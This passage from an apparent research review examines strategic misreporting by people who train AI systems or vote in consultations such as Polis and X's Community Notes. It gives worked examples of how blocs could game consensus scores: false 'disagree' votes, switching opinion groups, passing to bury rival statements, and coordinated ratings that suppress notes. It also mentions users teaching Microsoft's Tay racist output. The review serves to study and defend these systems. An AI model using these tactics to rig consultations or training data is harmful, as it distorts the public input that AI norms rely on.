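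*Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) suggests that concern for others is less dependable. In its experiments, participants' decisions trained an algorithm that would affect the payoffs of a future generation. Knowing this made participants more generous only if the algorithm's choices might also harm the participants themselves. Treiman and colleagues found no such dependence on personal risk. The results may differ because rejecting an unfair offer also punishes the person who made it, which people may find satisfying regardless of who benefits later.

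In another experiment, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) varied how much each person's decisions mattered to the algorithm. When each person's decisions mattered less, people chose more selfishly, and the resulting models favoured selfish choices. The researchers report that changes in incentives do not explain the effect. Large numbers of participants may therefore protect a consultation from misreporting less than hoped, because someone who is one of thousands may also feel less responsible for giving a considerate answer.

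### Listeners who adapt to a recommender

Many recommendation systems treat a click or a "like" as a sign that the user enjoyed the item. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people also use these signals to steer what the system shows them later. They recruited 750 people, 657 of whom remained in the analysis, and built a music player with buttons for liking, disliking and skipping songs.

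Participants listened to music in two five-minute sessions. The researchers told a random half that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. They told the other half that the researchers would use the study to learn what music the general population likes. In the first session, the researchers asked everyone to behave as they would on a service such as Spotify. Before the second, they told a random third that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to listening time. They told the rest nothing about this. The player chose songs at random for everyone, so differences in behaviour could not come from better or worse recommendations.

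Participants who believed that likes and dislikes mattered more used them on an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who believed that listening time mattered more. That is about 1.8 times as many (the paper's abstract gives 1.9). Participants who were given no information fell in between.

The promise of recommendations led people to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skip 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds and click 6.9 more times on other controls, such as pause. They also spent roughly a fifth less time on each song. They seem to have given up some enjoyment during the session to give the algorithm more feedback. Frequent Spotify users, who probably had more use for good recommendations, increased their likes and dislikes by 4.7, compared with 1.5 for infrequent users.

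Participants might have changed their behaviour just to please the researchers. Cen and colleagues give three reasons to think that this does not explain the results:

- Each person saw only one description of the study's purpose. People who expected recommendations had no way to know that the researchers would compare them with people who did not.
- Behaviour also changed in ways that the instructions did not mention. People told about listening time gave 3.0 fewer likes and dislikes than people told nothing, although their instructions did not refer to those buttons.
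- Younger and older participants responded differently to the promise of recommendations. Those under 35 mainly skipped more songs, while older participants mainly used the other buttons more.

The first reason is the most convincing. The second is weaker, because participants trying to please the researchers might also have ignored the buttons after hearing that listening time mattered. Cen and colleagues also cite changes in how much listening times varied between songs, but these were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only the age difference in fast skips was significant.

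Self-interest alone does not explain one result. If people adapted to the learning signal to get better recommendations, the information about likes should have had a larger effect on those who expected recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no clear evidence of this. People who thought they were helping to model the general population's taste also adapted to what they believed the algorithm was measuring. They may have been trying to make their views count, or just following instructions. Their position is closer to that of someone in an AI consultation than the position of people who expected recommendations.

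The experiment also shows how much a description alone can change the data. A developer who tells users that an AI learns from their ratings may receive many more ratings, even if neither the AI nor the users' opinions have changed. Cen and colleagues point out that users may even click more after a change of algorithm because they dislike the new recommendations and are trying to correct them.

After the experiment, the researchers asked participants whether they had ever tried to "talk" to the algorithms they used or "hide" things from them. About 47% described doing so, 28% did not and 25% gave unclear answers. These figures are rough because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share it counted as strategic varied with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of strategic behaviour, which may have prompted people to remember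 or report it.

The written answers show that some of this behaviour involves false signals. During the experiment, one participant approved a song they hated because they liked the band and wanted more punk music. Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed so that similar ones would not fill their feed. One gave likes to things they disliked, and dislikes to things they liked, to remain "purposefully unpredictable".

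*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) extends the question from individual users to collective efforts to amplify content. Survey respondents were asked whether they had interacted with an item, or avoided it, to change their future recommendations. Collective efforts are closer than individual ones to what a bloc might do in a consultation, where a change in the model affects everyone.

### When a shift counts as misreporting

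If someone rejects a $2 offer only because they are training an AI, the rejection misrepresents how they normally bargain. But it may be a better guide than their normal behaviour to whether they think an AI should offer people $2. People often accept treatment they consider unfair because refusing would cost them money, and accepting it doesn't mean they want a machine to treat others the same way.

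A developer who wants to predict how people bargain therefore has good reason to call the shift a bias, as Treiman and colleagues do. But a developer building a norm proxy wants to know how people think an AI should behave, and might prefer the answers people give when they know they are training an AI.

Whether a rejection is sincere therefore depends on the participant's view of that question. Two people might reject an offer of $3 for different reasons. One would normally take the money but thinks an AI should split the full amount evenly. For a norm proxy, this is a sincere report. The other thinks $3 is fair but expects most people to accept $1, and rejects the offer to pull the AI's offers up to $3. This is a strategic misreport, although both rejections look the same in the training data.

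Participants' beliefs about how the AI learns also matter. Suppose the AI learns to keep as much money as possible, so it makes the lowest offer that people will accept. Someone who considers $4 acceptable but would prefer $5 then has a reason to reject $4. If the AI instead learned which offers people consider fair, the same person could say that $4 is fair and $5 is better. In the 2023 experiments, participants did not know how the AI would learn. Treiman and colleagues predict that people would punish unfair offers more if they knew that the AI was maximising its own rewards.

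In the second experiment, participants who were training an AI also accepted fewer offers in the fair range, mainly because they rejected more $4 offers. They might have thought that an AI should offer an even split, or they might have rejected offers they found acceptable to push the AI toward higher ones. Those training an AI for themselves did not reject significantly more offers than those training it for others, so simple greed is an unlikely explanation, though people can also exaggerate on others' behalf.

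An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing what participants believe about the other trainers. A participant who learns that the others are more lenient has reason to change their answer if they are exaggerating to shift an average, but not if they sincerely think that an AI should offer $5. The 2023 experiments did not vary this belief. A simpler check would be to assure participants that their answers will not be used, ask them privately which offers an AI ought to make, and compare those answers with the offers they reject during training.

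Cen and colleagues varied what people believed about the learning process, but their main result doesn't measure false reports. A listener who gives twice as many likes may enjoy every one of those songs and just be expressing more opinions. The participant who approved a hated song clearly misreported their opinion of it, but did so to communicate a real preference for punk. Using that approval only to recommend similar music might serve the participant well, but a developer who used it to predict which songs people enjoy would learn something false.

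The same can happen when people vote on principles for an AI. Someone who wants the AI to be somewhat stricter might agree with a statement they find too strict. Their vote correctly indicates that they want a stricter AI, but misrepresents which rule they want it to follow.

Even sincere answers can be a bad basis for training if people idealise their own conduct. Treiman suggests that people training a self-driving car, for example, might drive more carefully than usual. She told Government Technology that a car that drove perfectly might be more dangerous in a city where drivers routinely run short yellow lights. The trainers may believe that everyone should stop at a yellow light and still not want their car to brake suddenly in front of someone who expects it to continue, so a developer would need to ask them about both situations.

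People who deliberately change their behaviour to train an AI may not be aiming for fairness either. Treiman and colleagues observe that people change their behaviour according to their own motives. In 2016, Twitter users intentionally taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist and antisemitic messages, and the account was offline within 16 hours. Some of those users may have held the views they taught it, while others may have found the result funny. Only the second group misreported their views, but the first group's sincerity would not have made Tay's messages acceptable.

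### Stated norms

Bargaining and listening to music are indirect ways to tell an AI how to behave. A direct test would ask people to state norms for an AI, tell a random half that a model will combine their answers to set its behaviour, and compare the two groups. No such study appears to have been published as of December 2026.

The nearest work, *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), studies what people consider appropriate for language models that act on someone's behalf in economic games, including the ultimatum game. Its hypotheses are that people will consider it less appropriate for a language model than for a human to reject a human's offer, and more appropriate to reject an offer from a language model than one from a human. If people do hold different norms for humans and machines, their ordinary behaviour is not a reliable baseline for judging what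 they say an AI should do.

A developer might instead try to use a simulation of each participant as the baseline. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compares people with AI models built to imitate each of them, and includes questions based on Cen and colleagues' work on strategic behaviour on online platforms. In another part of the study, on whether it is fair to target advertising by demographic group, the models' average ratings were close to people's. But the models' ratings clustered around the mean, while people were more likely to use the whole scale. If the same happened with norms for AI, a developer who treated the gap between a person's answers and their simulation's as exaggeration would wrongly flag many people whose strong views were sincere.

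## Polis: what exaggeration and blocs can do, and what the records show

Polis is an open-source website for finding out what large groups of people agree on. Governments, campaigners and researchers use it, and it collected the votes behind the public constitution on which Anthropic trained a model in 2023. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) reports that vTaiwan, Taiwan's public consultation process, used Polis in December 2024 to ask how the country should regulate AI. An analyst of these consultations sees people's votes but not their actual opinions, and so has to guess whether the votes are sincere.

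### From votes to opinion groups

An organiser opens a Polis conversation with a topic and a few "seed" statements. Participants see one short statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can also write statements for others to vote on. Organisers can approve each new statement before other participants see it or remove unsuitable ones afterwards.

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* how the software sorts participants into groups. It records "agree" as 1, "disagree" as −1 and "pass" as 0, and fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out most people who cast fewer than seven votes. Principal component analysis then finds the two dimensions that capture most of the variation in the votes, and the software uses them to map participants so that people who vote alike are close together. A clustering algorithm divides the map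 into two to five opinion groups, choosing the number that separates the groups most clearly.

Polis measures common ground with a score called group-informed consensus. For each group, the software estimates the agreement rate as

(agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

and then multiplies the groups' rates together. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one-half before anyone has voted and keep a few early votes from producing extreme rates. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, published by the nonprofit that maintains Polis, says that the score is meant to counter the tyranny of the majority. A single small group that opposes a statement can keep its score low even if all the other groups support it unanimously.

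Polis uses a bridging algorithm, a scoring method that favours items approved by people who usually disagree. Community Notes, the system on X in which users add context to posts, uses another. Such methods assume that a statement represents the public if otherwise dissimilar people endorse it, which Revel and Pénigaud call the "bridging hypothesis". Polis measures dissimilarity only by how people vote on other statements, and they can misreport their views in those votes too.

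### The vote behind the public constitution

For Collective Constitutional AI, a survey company matched the 1,002 participants to the US adult population by age, gender, income and region. Huang and colleagues used two screening questions to admit only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it. They added this filter because pilot participants were confused and wrote off-topic statements.

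The participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper gives 34, which is the number of votes per submitted statement.) The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the 1,127 submitted statements and kept 275, removing those that were hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant, duplicated or technically infeasible. The team also removed participants it considered invalid.

Polis found two opinion groups. Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by group-informed consensus and kept the highest-scoring ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723, which corresponds to about 85% agreement in both groups. The median score was 0.70, just below the cut-off.

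Several features of the project made manipulation difficult. The sample was closed, so an outside campaign could not send its supporters to take part. Moderators merged similar statements, so a bloc could not give an idea extra weight by submitting it many times. The team also chose the cut-off after the vote, so participants could not know which statements would be close to it.

A bloc also couldn't be sure that getting a principle into the constitution would change the model much. In this kind of training, a principle affects the model only through prompts to which it is relevant. Huang and colleagues used the same prompts for the public constitution as for Anthropic's own, and later called this a likely mistake because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to those prompts.

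None of these safeguards tests whether people meant their votes. The screening questions checked whether people were familiar with AI, and the moderators judged the content of statements.

### Voting against an acceptable statement

Polis leaves little room for exaggeration because participants cannot say how strongly they agree. A pass lowers a statement's consensus score as much as a disagreement does, so someone who is unsure about the statement cannot lower its score further by voting "disagree". But the false vote does change that person's position on the map. If many people voted "disagree" when they were only unsure, the groups could look further apart than they are.

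Small and colleagues plan to let participants mark statements as important to them. This would show developers which principles people care about most, but it would also give participants a new way to exaggerate, by marking every statement they support.

If the groups and the cut-off were fixed in advance, nobody with separable preferences would have a reason to lie, because agreeing with a statement always raises its score and disagreeing or passing always lowers it. An incentive to lie arises when statements compete for a limited number of places, as they did for the 95 ideas. If only one place is left, a participant who likes two principles but cares much more about one could get that one in by voting against the other.

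The product gives such votes a lot of power. Suppose 54 of the 60 people in group one agree with a statement, and 12 of the 40 in group two do. The score is (55/62) × (13/42), or about 0.27. If the 12 supporters in group two vote "disagree" to help a rival statement, the score falls to (55/62) × (1/42), or about 0.02. In a plain majority vote the statement would still pass, with 54 votes out of 100.

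A small bloc also has more influence when fewer people vote on a statement. In the vote for the public constitution, the 275 statements received an average of at most 139 votes each. Suppose 70 people from each group vote on a statement, and everyone in one group agrees. Then 19 people in the other group can keep the score below the 0.723 cut-off by disagreeing or passing. When the score is already close to the cut-off, one person can be enough. If 61 of 70 people in one group and 60 of 70 in the other agree, the score is 0.730, but it drops to 0.718 if one of them disagrees instead.

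A bloc gains even more power if the software treats it as a separate group. Suppose 1,000 people vote on a statement, and a bloc of 100 opposes it while 90% of the others agree. If the bloc's members are spread evenly across two groups of 500, the score is 0.65. If they form a third group of their own, the same votes give a score of 0.008. Members could try to form such a group by voting alike on other statements, and differently from everyone else. A sincere minority with distinctive views gets the same veto, as the developers intended.

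### Joining the other group

People can also raise the score of a statement they support by getting the software to place them with its opponents. In the earlier example, 54 of 60 people in group one and 12 of 40 in group two agreed. Suppose 20 of the supporters in group one vote like members of group two on other statements, and the software reclassifies them:

| | Group one | Group two | Overall agreement | Score |
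|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 54 of 60 agree | 12 of 40 agree | 66% | 0.27 |
| After | 34 of 40 agree | 32 of 60 agree | 66% | 0.44 |

The 20 people voted sincerely on the statement itself but misreported their views on the other statements, which made the two groups appear to have found common ground.

Those false votes also support statements that the 20 people oppose, but the effect may be small. Suppose 6 of 60 people in group one and 36 of 40 in group two agree with one of these statements, which gives it a score of 0.10. If the 20 people falsely agree with it and move to group two, its score rises only to 0.15, because most of those who remain in group one still oppose it.

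The example assumes that the groups otherwise stay the same, but the software redraws them as votes come in. It also requires people to coordinate, since one person switching groups alone would raise the first statement's score only from 0.275 to 0.288. In a conversation with ten times as many people, that effect would be about a tenth as large.

If organisers choose to show the map, participants can easily find out how to switch groups. They can see their own position and the outlines of the groups, and click on a group to see which statements set it apart. Switching may also take few votes. To correct for missing votes, the software multiplies each person's distance from the centre of the map by √(C/C_p), where C is the number of statements and C_p is the number the person has voted on. With 128 statements, this quadruples the distance for someone who has voted on eight. A few false votes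 on divisive statements might therefore be enough to switch groups, although participants cannot choose which statements they see.

*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with two groups of fixed size and a given number of supporters, the product of the groups' support rates is highest when the supporters are split as evenly as possible between the groups in number, not in proportion to the groups' sizes. With groups of 70 and 30 people and 60 supporters in total, a proportional split (42 and 18) gives an unsmoothed score of 0.36, while an even split (30 and 30) gives 0.43. An additional supporter therefore has more influence on the score if classed in the group with fewer supporters.

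Another platform, Remesh, usually defines its groups in advance, for example as Israelis and Palestinians, and scores a statement by the agreement rate in the group that agrees with it least. When groups are defined in advance, participants cannot change groups by voting differently on other statements, but a group can still lower a statement's score by insincerely rejecting it.

Blair and colleagues propose a score that does not depend on a single division into groups. It is calculated by taking every pair of people who support a statement and adding up how often the two disagree on other statements. This would stop a bloc from gaining a veto by forming its own group. Supporters could still gain by lying, however. Two supporters who vote alike on everything add nothing to the score, so someone who wanted a statement to score well would have a reason to disagree with its other supporters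 on other statements. Blair and colleagues do not analyse this incentive, but they acknowledge that their scores do not distinguish strategic voting from other sources of disagreement.

### Which statements people see

Most participants vote on only some of the statements, so influencing which ones they see can matter as much as voting. The software picks the next statement at random, but gives some a higher chance than others. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, gives the formula from the source code:

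priority = [(1 − p) × a × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

Here S is the number of votes on the statement, a is (agree votes + 1)/(S + 2), and p is (passes + 1)/(S + 2). E measures how far a vote on the statement would place someone from the centre of the map, so statements that separate the groups score higher. The last factor boosts new statements, starting at 9 and falling to 5 after five votes and 3 after ten.

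A few early votes can have a large effect. If E stays the same, the first five votes change a statement's priority as follows:

| First five votes | Priority compared with a statement that has no votes |
|---|---|
| All agree | 2.7 times as high |
| All disagree | About 1/14 |
| All pass | About 1/490 |

Polis automatically records a statement's author as agreeing with it. If the priority formula counts that vote, five passes by other people reduce the statement's priority to about 1/160 of its starting value, which is still enough to hide it from most participants. Participants might also see it too rarely for later votes to raise its priority again.

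A bloc that wanted to keep a rival statement out of sight would therefore do better to pass on it, claiming to be unsure, than to disagree with it. Its members couldn't request the statement, but those online when it appeared would probably see it soon, because Polis boosts new statements.

Sincere passes can have the same effect. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* mentions a discussion about whether technical language leads participants to pass on expert statements. A useful statement about how an AI handles medical data could disappear because the first five people to see it didn't understand it and passed.

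The formula also favours agreement over disagreement. With ten votes each, a statement everyone supports has 121 times the priority of one everyone opposes, and with 30 votes each, it has 961 times the priority. Early supporters can therefore help a statement reach more people, though they cannot make those people agree with it.

The order in which statements appear matters more when there are many of them. Gelauff found that in conversations with few statements, the median participant voted on 93% of them, so the order hardly mattered. In open-ended conversations, the figure was 15%. Participants in the vote for the public constitution cast enough votes to cover about 14% of the 275 statements, so the order could have had a considerable effect.

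The formula has not always applied. The software gave every statement the same chance of being shown until January 2018, and did so again from March 2025 to July 2026 because of a bug. Early passes could not hide a statement during those periods. Gelauff suggests that researchers could use the bug as a natural experiment on how the formula affects voting, if they can establish which conversations the bug affected.

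### The records of 119 conversations

Gelauff searched the internet for public Polis data and collected 271 conversations with about 8.6 million votes. The main analysis covers 119 of them. Most of the others had fewer than 100 voters or no single clear voting period. Gelauff excluded two over concerns about vote integrity but does not describe the problem. It may have been bots, repeated voting or something else, so the two exclusions do not show that people voted insincerely.

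The median conversation had 332 participants, 128 statements and 10,449 votes. In a conversation this size, a few dozen people acting together could have a large effect, especially on statements that only some participants saw.

A "participant" in these data is a browser cookie. Someone who deletes the cookie or uses a second device may count as two people, and two people who share a browser may count as one. About 8.5% of participants returned for a second session, though the true share may be higher because the software can record returning people as new. Most participants therefore leave only a few minutes of votes, so there is little to compare a suspicious vote with.

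Gelauff comes closest to measuring insincerity with a test of whether people agree with the statements they write. The test predicts an author's opinion from their earlier votes. If the author supported earlier statements whose other supporters also tended to support the new one, the test predicts that the author agrees with it. Gelauff could calculate a prediction for 6,980 of 14,105 statements. The test predicted that the author would disagree with 1,289 of those 6,980 (18.5%).

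Some authors may have strategically written statements they opposed. For example, someone could write a crude version of their opponents' view so that people would reject it. There are also innocent explanations for why authors might appear to oppose their own statements. They may submit a view they have heard elsewhere to find out what others think of it, or they may hold an unusual combination of opinions that a prediction based on other people's votes would get wrong. The predictions can also be noisy, because two statements needed only ten voters in common to count.

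On average, authors appeared to favour their own statements. Predicted support for these was 0.078 higher than for the next statement by someone else that the same author voted on (95% interval 0.052 to 0.107). The 18.5% is therefore best read as an upper range for error, curiosity and strategy combined, and the data do not show how large each part is. Interpreting it would require knowing how often the same test wrongly predicts disagreement when people have sincerely voted "agree".

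The automatic vote can be wrong even when the author has no strategy. If someone submits a statement they oppose just to see the reaction, Polis still records them as agreeing with it. A developer who used Polis data to model individual people would do well to delete the automatic votes first.

### Organised turnout and the developers' view of gaming

The Computational Democracy Project's *Gaming Polis* acknowledges several ways to game the platform and says many would be "trivial to detect in the underlying data". It does not describe these methods, because doing so might help attackers. It recommends stricter access controls and additional analysis for organisations worried about bots or targeted attacks, but says gaming is not a concern for most organisations.

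Polis's developers do not regard a large turnout from one camp as gaming. They call it "extremely valuable", because organisers may know less than they think about what these people believe. This fits the distinction between a bloc that misreports its views and one that shows up to say what it really thinks. Polis's most prominent consultation, a 2015 vTaiwan conversation about Uber, relied on turnout by interested parties. The organisers invited Uber drivers and taxi drivers, along with passengers and the general public.

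Campaigns have also recruited participants openly. Extinction Rebellion's *Guide to Polis* offers supporters flyers, stickers with QR codes and template emails for a conversation called "Polis on Water", including an email for allied groups to send to their own networks. This is evidence of organised turnout, not of insincere voting. Neither Gelauff nor Small and colleagues describe a campaign telling supporters to vote against their real views. But such instructions could easily circulate in private, so their absence from these studies is only weak evidence that the practice is rare.

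The consensus score limits what turnout can achieve. In the example where 54 of 60 people in group one and 12 of 40 in group two agree, doubling group one to 108 supporters out of 120 would leave the score at about 0.28, because the additional people cannot make group two agree. They could still affect the result indirectly, because their votes influence the map and might cause the software to split their camp into two groups, each with its own veto.

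The developers' confidence about detection is plausible for crude attacks, since hundreds of accounts casting identical votes within a few minutes would stand out. But a burst of votes isn't suspicious by itself. The largest conversation Gelauff collected, run by the German political movement Aufstehen, received 26% of its responses in the first 24 hours. Real people who each cast a few false votes would be much harder to detect, particularly if they voted sincerely on everything else.

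### What anonymous votes cannot show

In the vTaiwan conversation, the group that opposed Uber tended to reject the statement that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but did not dispute that taxi services could improve. Some taxi drivers may have thought the accusation was false, while others may have thought it was true but worried that agreeing would help Uber. Both would have voted the same way, and the records contain no separate measure of what the drivers believed.

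An analyst could look for people who give inconsistent answers to similar statements. But Small and colleagues found that several topics with broad support became divisive when participants worded them differently, so inconsistent answers may be sincere responses to the wording. Moderators also remove many near-duplicates, which leaves fewer statements to compare.

Voting times are also inconclusive. Gelauff found that participants took about 10% longer to vote when they disagreed with the majority than when they agreed. Someone working out which vote would help their side might hesitate, but so might someone who sincerely holds an unpopular view.

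Investigators would also find it hard to tell how much a suspicious set of votes changed the result. Polis updates its groups continuously and starts each update from the previous one, but the public data contain only the final state. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes, the number of groups differed from the reported number in 42 of 112 conversations. If an investigator removed the suspicious votes and got different groups, the recalculation alone could explain the change.

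The consensus ranking can be unstable even when everyone is sincere. Blair and colleagues took complete votes from two experiments at French presidential elections, deleted some at random and compared the new rankings with the originals. The Polis ranking became noticeably less accurate when fewer than half the votes remained. When they simulated the way Polis selects statements, rankings based on very few votes were negatively correlated with the originals. The simulations recalculated the groups from scratch, so they do not reproduce Polis exactly. But in a typical Polis dataset from one public archive, participants had cast only about 15% of the possible votes. A statement's unexpected fall in the ranking is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

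The public data also leave out which statements each participant saw and when moderators approved or removed them, so an analyst cannot tell whether a group avoided voting on a statement or never had the chance.

Switching groups would be especially hard to detect. The 20 people in the earlier example would vote with group two on most issues and with group one on the statement they wanted to promote. Sincere people with mixed views vote the same way, so an organiser who removed everyone with this pattern would also remove many of the people whose votes a bridging algorithm relies on to identify common ground.

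Asking participants again in private could reveal the difference, if the sample is closed and the survey company can still contact its members. In an open conversation that identifies people only by a cookie, the organiser cannot contact them.

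## Coordinated ratings in Community Notes and in simulated deliberative polls

X's Community Notes leaves a fuller record than Polis does. Contributors write short notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful". X publishes the scoring code and, after 48 hours, the ratings. Researchers can therefore add false ratings to a copy of the real data, rerun the scoring and see which notes would have appeared.

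### How the scoring works

The software counts the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe how it predicts the rating that user u gives to note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general level of ratings, i_u is the rater's leniency and i_n is the note's quality. The last term measures how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's. The software learns all these values from the ratings alone. X shows a note only if its quality term passes about 0.40 and its viewpoint value lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

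When it fits the model, the software penalises large values, and the penalty on quality is five times the penalty on viewpoint. If a match of viewpoints can explain a note's support, the model therefore mostly explains it that way. Suppose 20 raters of average leniency all rate a note "Helpful". The general level is about 0.17, which leaves 0.83 of each rating to explain. If the raters' positions stay fixed, the model gives these results:

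| Who rates the note "Helpful" | Quality term |
|---|---|
| 20 raters, all at viewpoint 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 100 raters, all at viewpoint 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 10 raters at 0.5 and 10 at −0.5 | 0.57 |

The note's quality term never passes 0.37, however many supporters with a viewpoint score of 0.5 it attracts. But the model estimates people's viewpoints only from how they rated other notes, so it counts support from a bloc with diverse-looking rating histories as broad agreement, whatever the bloc's members really think.

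The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), it works as though every note started with about nine ratings of zero. If a note's ratings exceed what leniency and viewpoint predict by 0.6 on average, the note needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40.

### Ratings that have the opposite effect

With fixed groups, agreeing with a statement on Polis always raises its score, but a "Helpful" rating on Community Notes can lower a note's score. Suppose a note has exactly the 18 ratings it needs, and a lenient contributor who shares its viewpoint adds a "Helpful" rating that is only 0.3 above the model's prediction. The note's quality term falls from 0.400 to 0.397, which puts it below the threshold.

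Selvam and colleagues prove that a "Not Helpful" rating can likewise raise a note's score. When the raters' positions are fixed, scoring a note amounts to fitting a line to its ratings, plotted by viewpoint. The quality term is the line's height at the neutral point. In the example above, 20 supporters at 0.5 gave a quality term of 0.31. If someone at viewpoint 1 rates the note "Not Helpful", the line tilts because support seems to grow towards the other side, and the quality term rises to 0.34. A "Helpful" rating from the same person would leave it at 0.31.

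Such cases are probably rare, and few contributors could recognise one. But because they can occur, X cannot truthfully promise that a sincere rating always helps the side a contributor favours.

### How few ratings it takes

Selvam and colleagues used the complete public data up to January 2025, which contains 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes. They limited their analysis to notes less than two weeks old, because X locks the status of older ones, and estimated how many extra ratings would lift each note over the threshold. The table gives the share of these notes that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could lift. The first results column uses only the range of viewpoints that simulated accounts achieved in a separate test, and the second uses the wider range found among real contributors.

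| Notes with a quality term below | Narrower range | Wider range |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (the "Not Helpful" threshold) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the median) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (the threshold for display) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 10.7%" is thus the result for notes below the median under the more generous assumption. These notes are not necessarily bad, since a good note with few ratings also scores low. The simulation only added ratings to the core model, and no one manipulated the live platform. It leaves out the further ratings that a note would attract once it appeared, which might cause the note to stop being shown.

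X also has defences that the simulation leaves out. It looks for groups of accounts that keep rating the same notes, recalculates scores without the most active raters, and requires at least four "Helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale. After this research it added another check, which compares a note's score with its score among contributors X asked for a rating. If the two differ too much, X does not show the note. Selvam and colleagues estimate that lifting one note costs about $30 without such a check, and that sampling 1% of contributors would multiply the cost by a hundred. They calculated this increase rather than measuring it from attacks prevented. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes, and a fifth was an intern there.

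The threat model is one adversary who controls all the accounts. Real people would find this attack harder, because they would have to rate many other notes insincerely before their histories looked diverse. But a bloc that already contains people with opposing views could trade support, as voters on separate principles can. For example, one member could back a note about a politician they like in return for help with another note. These ratings would be false, but the model would count them as agreement between people with opposing views.

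### Blocking notes is easier than promoting them

Laprevotte, who does not work for X, tested coordinated ratings on a reimplementation of the core model. The test drew 10,000 notes that were still waiting and 10,000 that X had published, and added ratings from accounts with established histories:

| Coordinated accounts, at most | Waiting notes promoted | Published notes suppressed |
|---|---|---|
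| 1 | 0.2% | 24.4% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 66.4% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 82.9% |
| 20 | 66.5% | 92.6% |

The difference probably arises partly because X publishes notes once they clear the threshold, so many sit just above it. The exact percentages are less certain than the direction of the difference, because the reimplementation omits several of X's filters and passes only about 60% of the notes that the real core model published.

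A rule that makes notes harder to suppress can also make them easier to promote. Laprevotte proposes that X also publish any note whose evidence is at least as strong, on eight measures, as that of five notes it has already published. With this rule added, one account could suppress 5.6% of published notes instead of 24.4%, but five accounts could promote 17.7% of waiting notes instead of 4.0%.

Suppressing a whole category of notes takes many more people. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's code on simulated data with 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes. Some raters behaved normally except that they rated down helpful notes from one side. When they made up about 20% of all raters, every helpful note from that side stayed hidden, while other notes were unaffected. In more polarised populations, as few as 5% could suppress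 90% of the notes they targeted. The simulated notes had 92 ratings each on average, so a 20% bloc supplied about 18 per note, which is broadly consistent with Laprevotte's figures.

These simulated raters do not have to disguise themselves and lie only about the notes they want to stop, so they are more like strategic participants in a consultation than an adversary with many accounts is. Because their behaviour is assumed, the study shows what such a bloc could achieve but does not show that one exists.

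### Filters and honest minorities

X's code drops raters whose ratings match the final result less than two-thirds of the time. Truong and colleagues found that this filter removed most raters who marked down helpful notes of every kind, as long as those raters made up less than about 12% of the population. Above that share, their ratings shifted the final results, so those ratings no longer looked wrong.

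Judging raters by whether they agree with the result may also change the ratings honest people give. In September 2022, X began to base the right to write notes on such agreement. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 1,202 contributors who were active before and after the change. The correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Across all raters, the share on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%.

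The paper explains this with a model in which people report a weighted average of their own view and the result they expect. Someone who would rate a note 0.2, expects a result of 0.8, and gives their own view 60% of the weight reports 0.44. Such a person misreports to keep their standing rather than to change the note's status.

The evidence fits this explanation but does not establish it. X relaxed its standard for helpful notes around the same time, and every contributor faced the new rule, so there was no comparison group. Contributors may also have become less partisan or chosen different notes to rate.

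Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose behaviour the model predicts well, whether or not they agree with the majority. But a committed partisan can be very predictable, and so could also gain weight. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, instead give more weight to raters whose ratings follow the estimated quality of notes after the model has removed the effect of viewpoint. They compare this to peer prediction.

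A test of the new weights used 45 million real ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election and added coordinated "Not Helpful" ratings from groups of 10 to 80 established raters. The new weights reduced the average squared change in the targeted notes' scores by 8% to 39%. The attack still had some effect, partly because the attackers started with good records. Schemes that give accurate labelers more influence have the same weakness.

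Ratings alone rarely show whether a bloc coordinated them. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, found that 30.2% of 43,782 displayed notes later disappeared. Once a note was visible, contributors with views like its author's became more supportive and those with opposing views became more negative. A bloc trying to remove the note would produce this pattern, but so would sincere opponents seeing it for the first time.

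### A poll where sharing an argument helps little

In a deliberative poll, people consider arguments before they vote. If participants submit more arguments than anyone can read, software has to choose which ones each voter sees, and a bloc can try to crowd out other participants' arguments. In *Rules Before Oracles*, Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026) simulated such polls with about 1,000 voters, who each saw up to 20 arguments per side. The software ranked arguments by endorsements and by links between them. The outcome measure was completeness, the share of the reasons raised so far that a voter's list covers.

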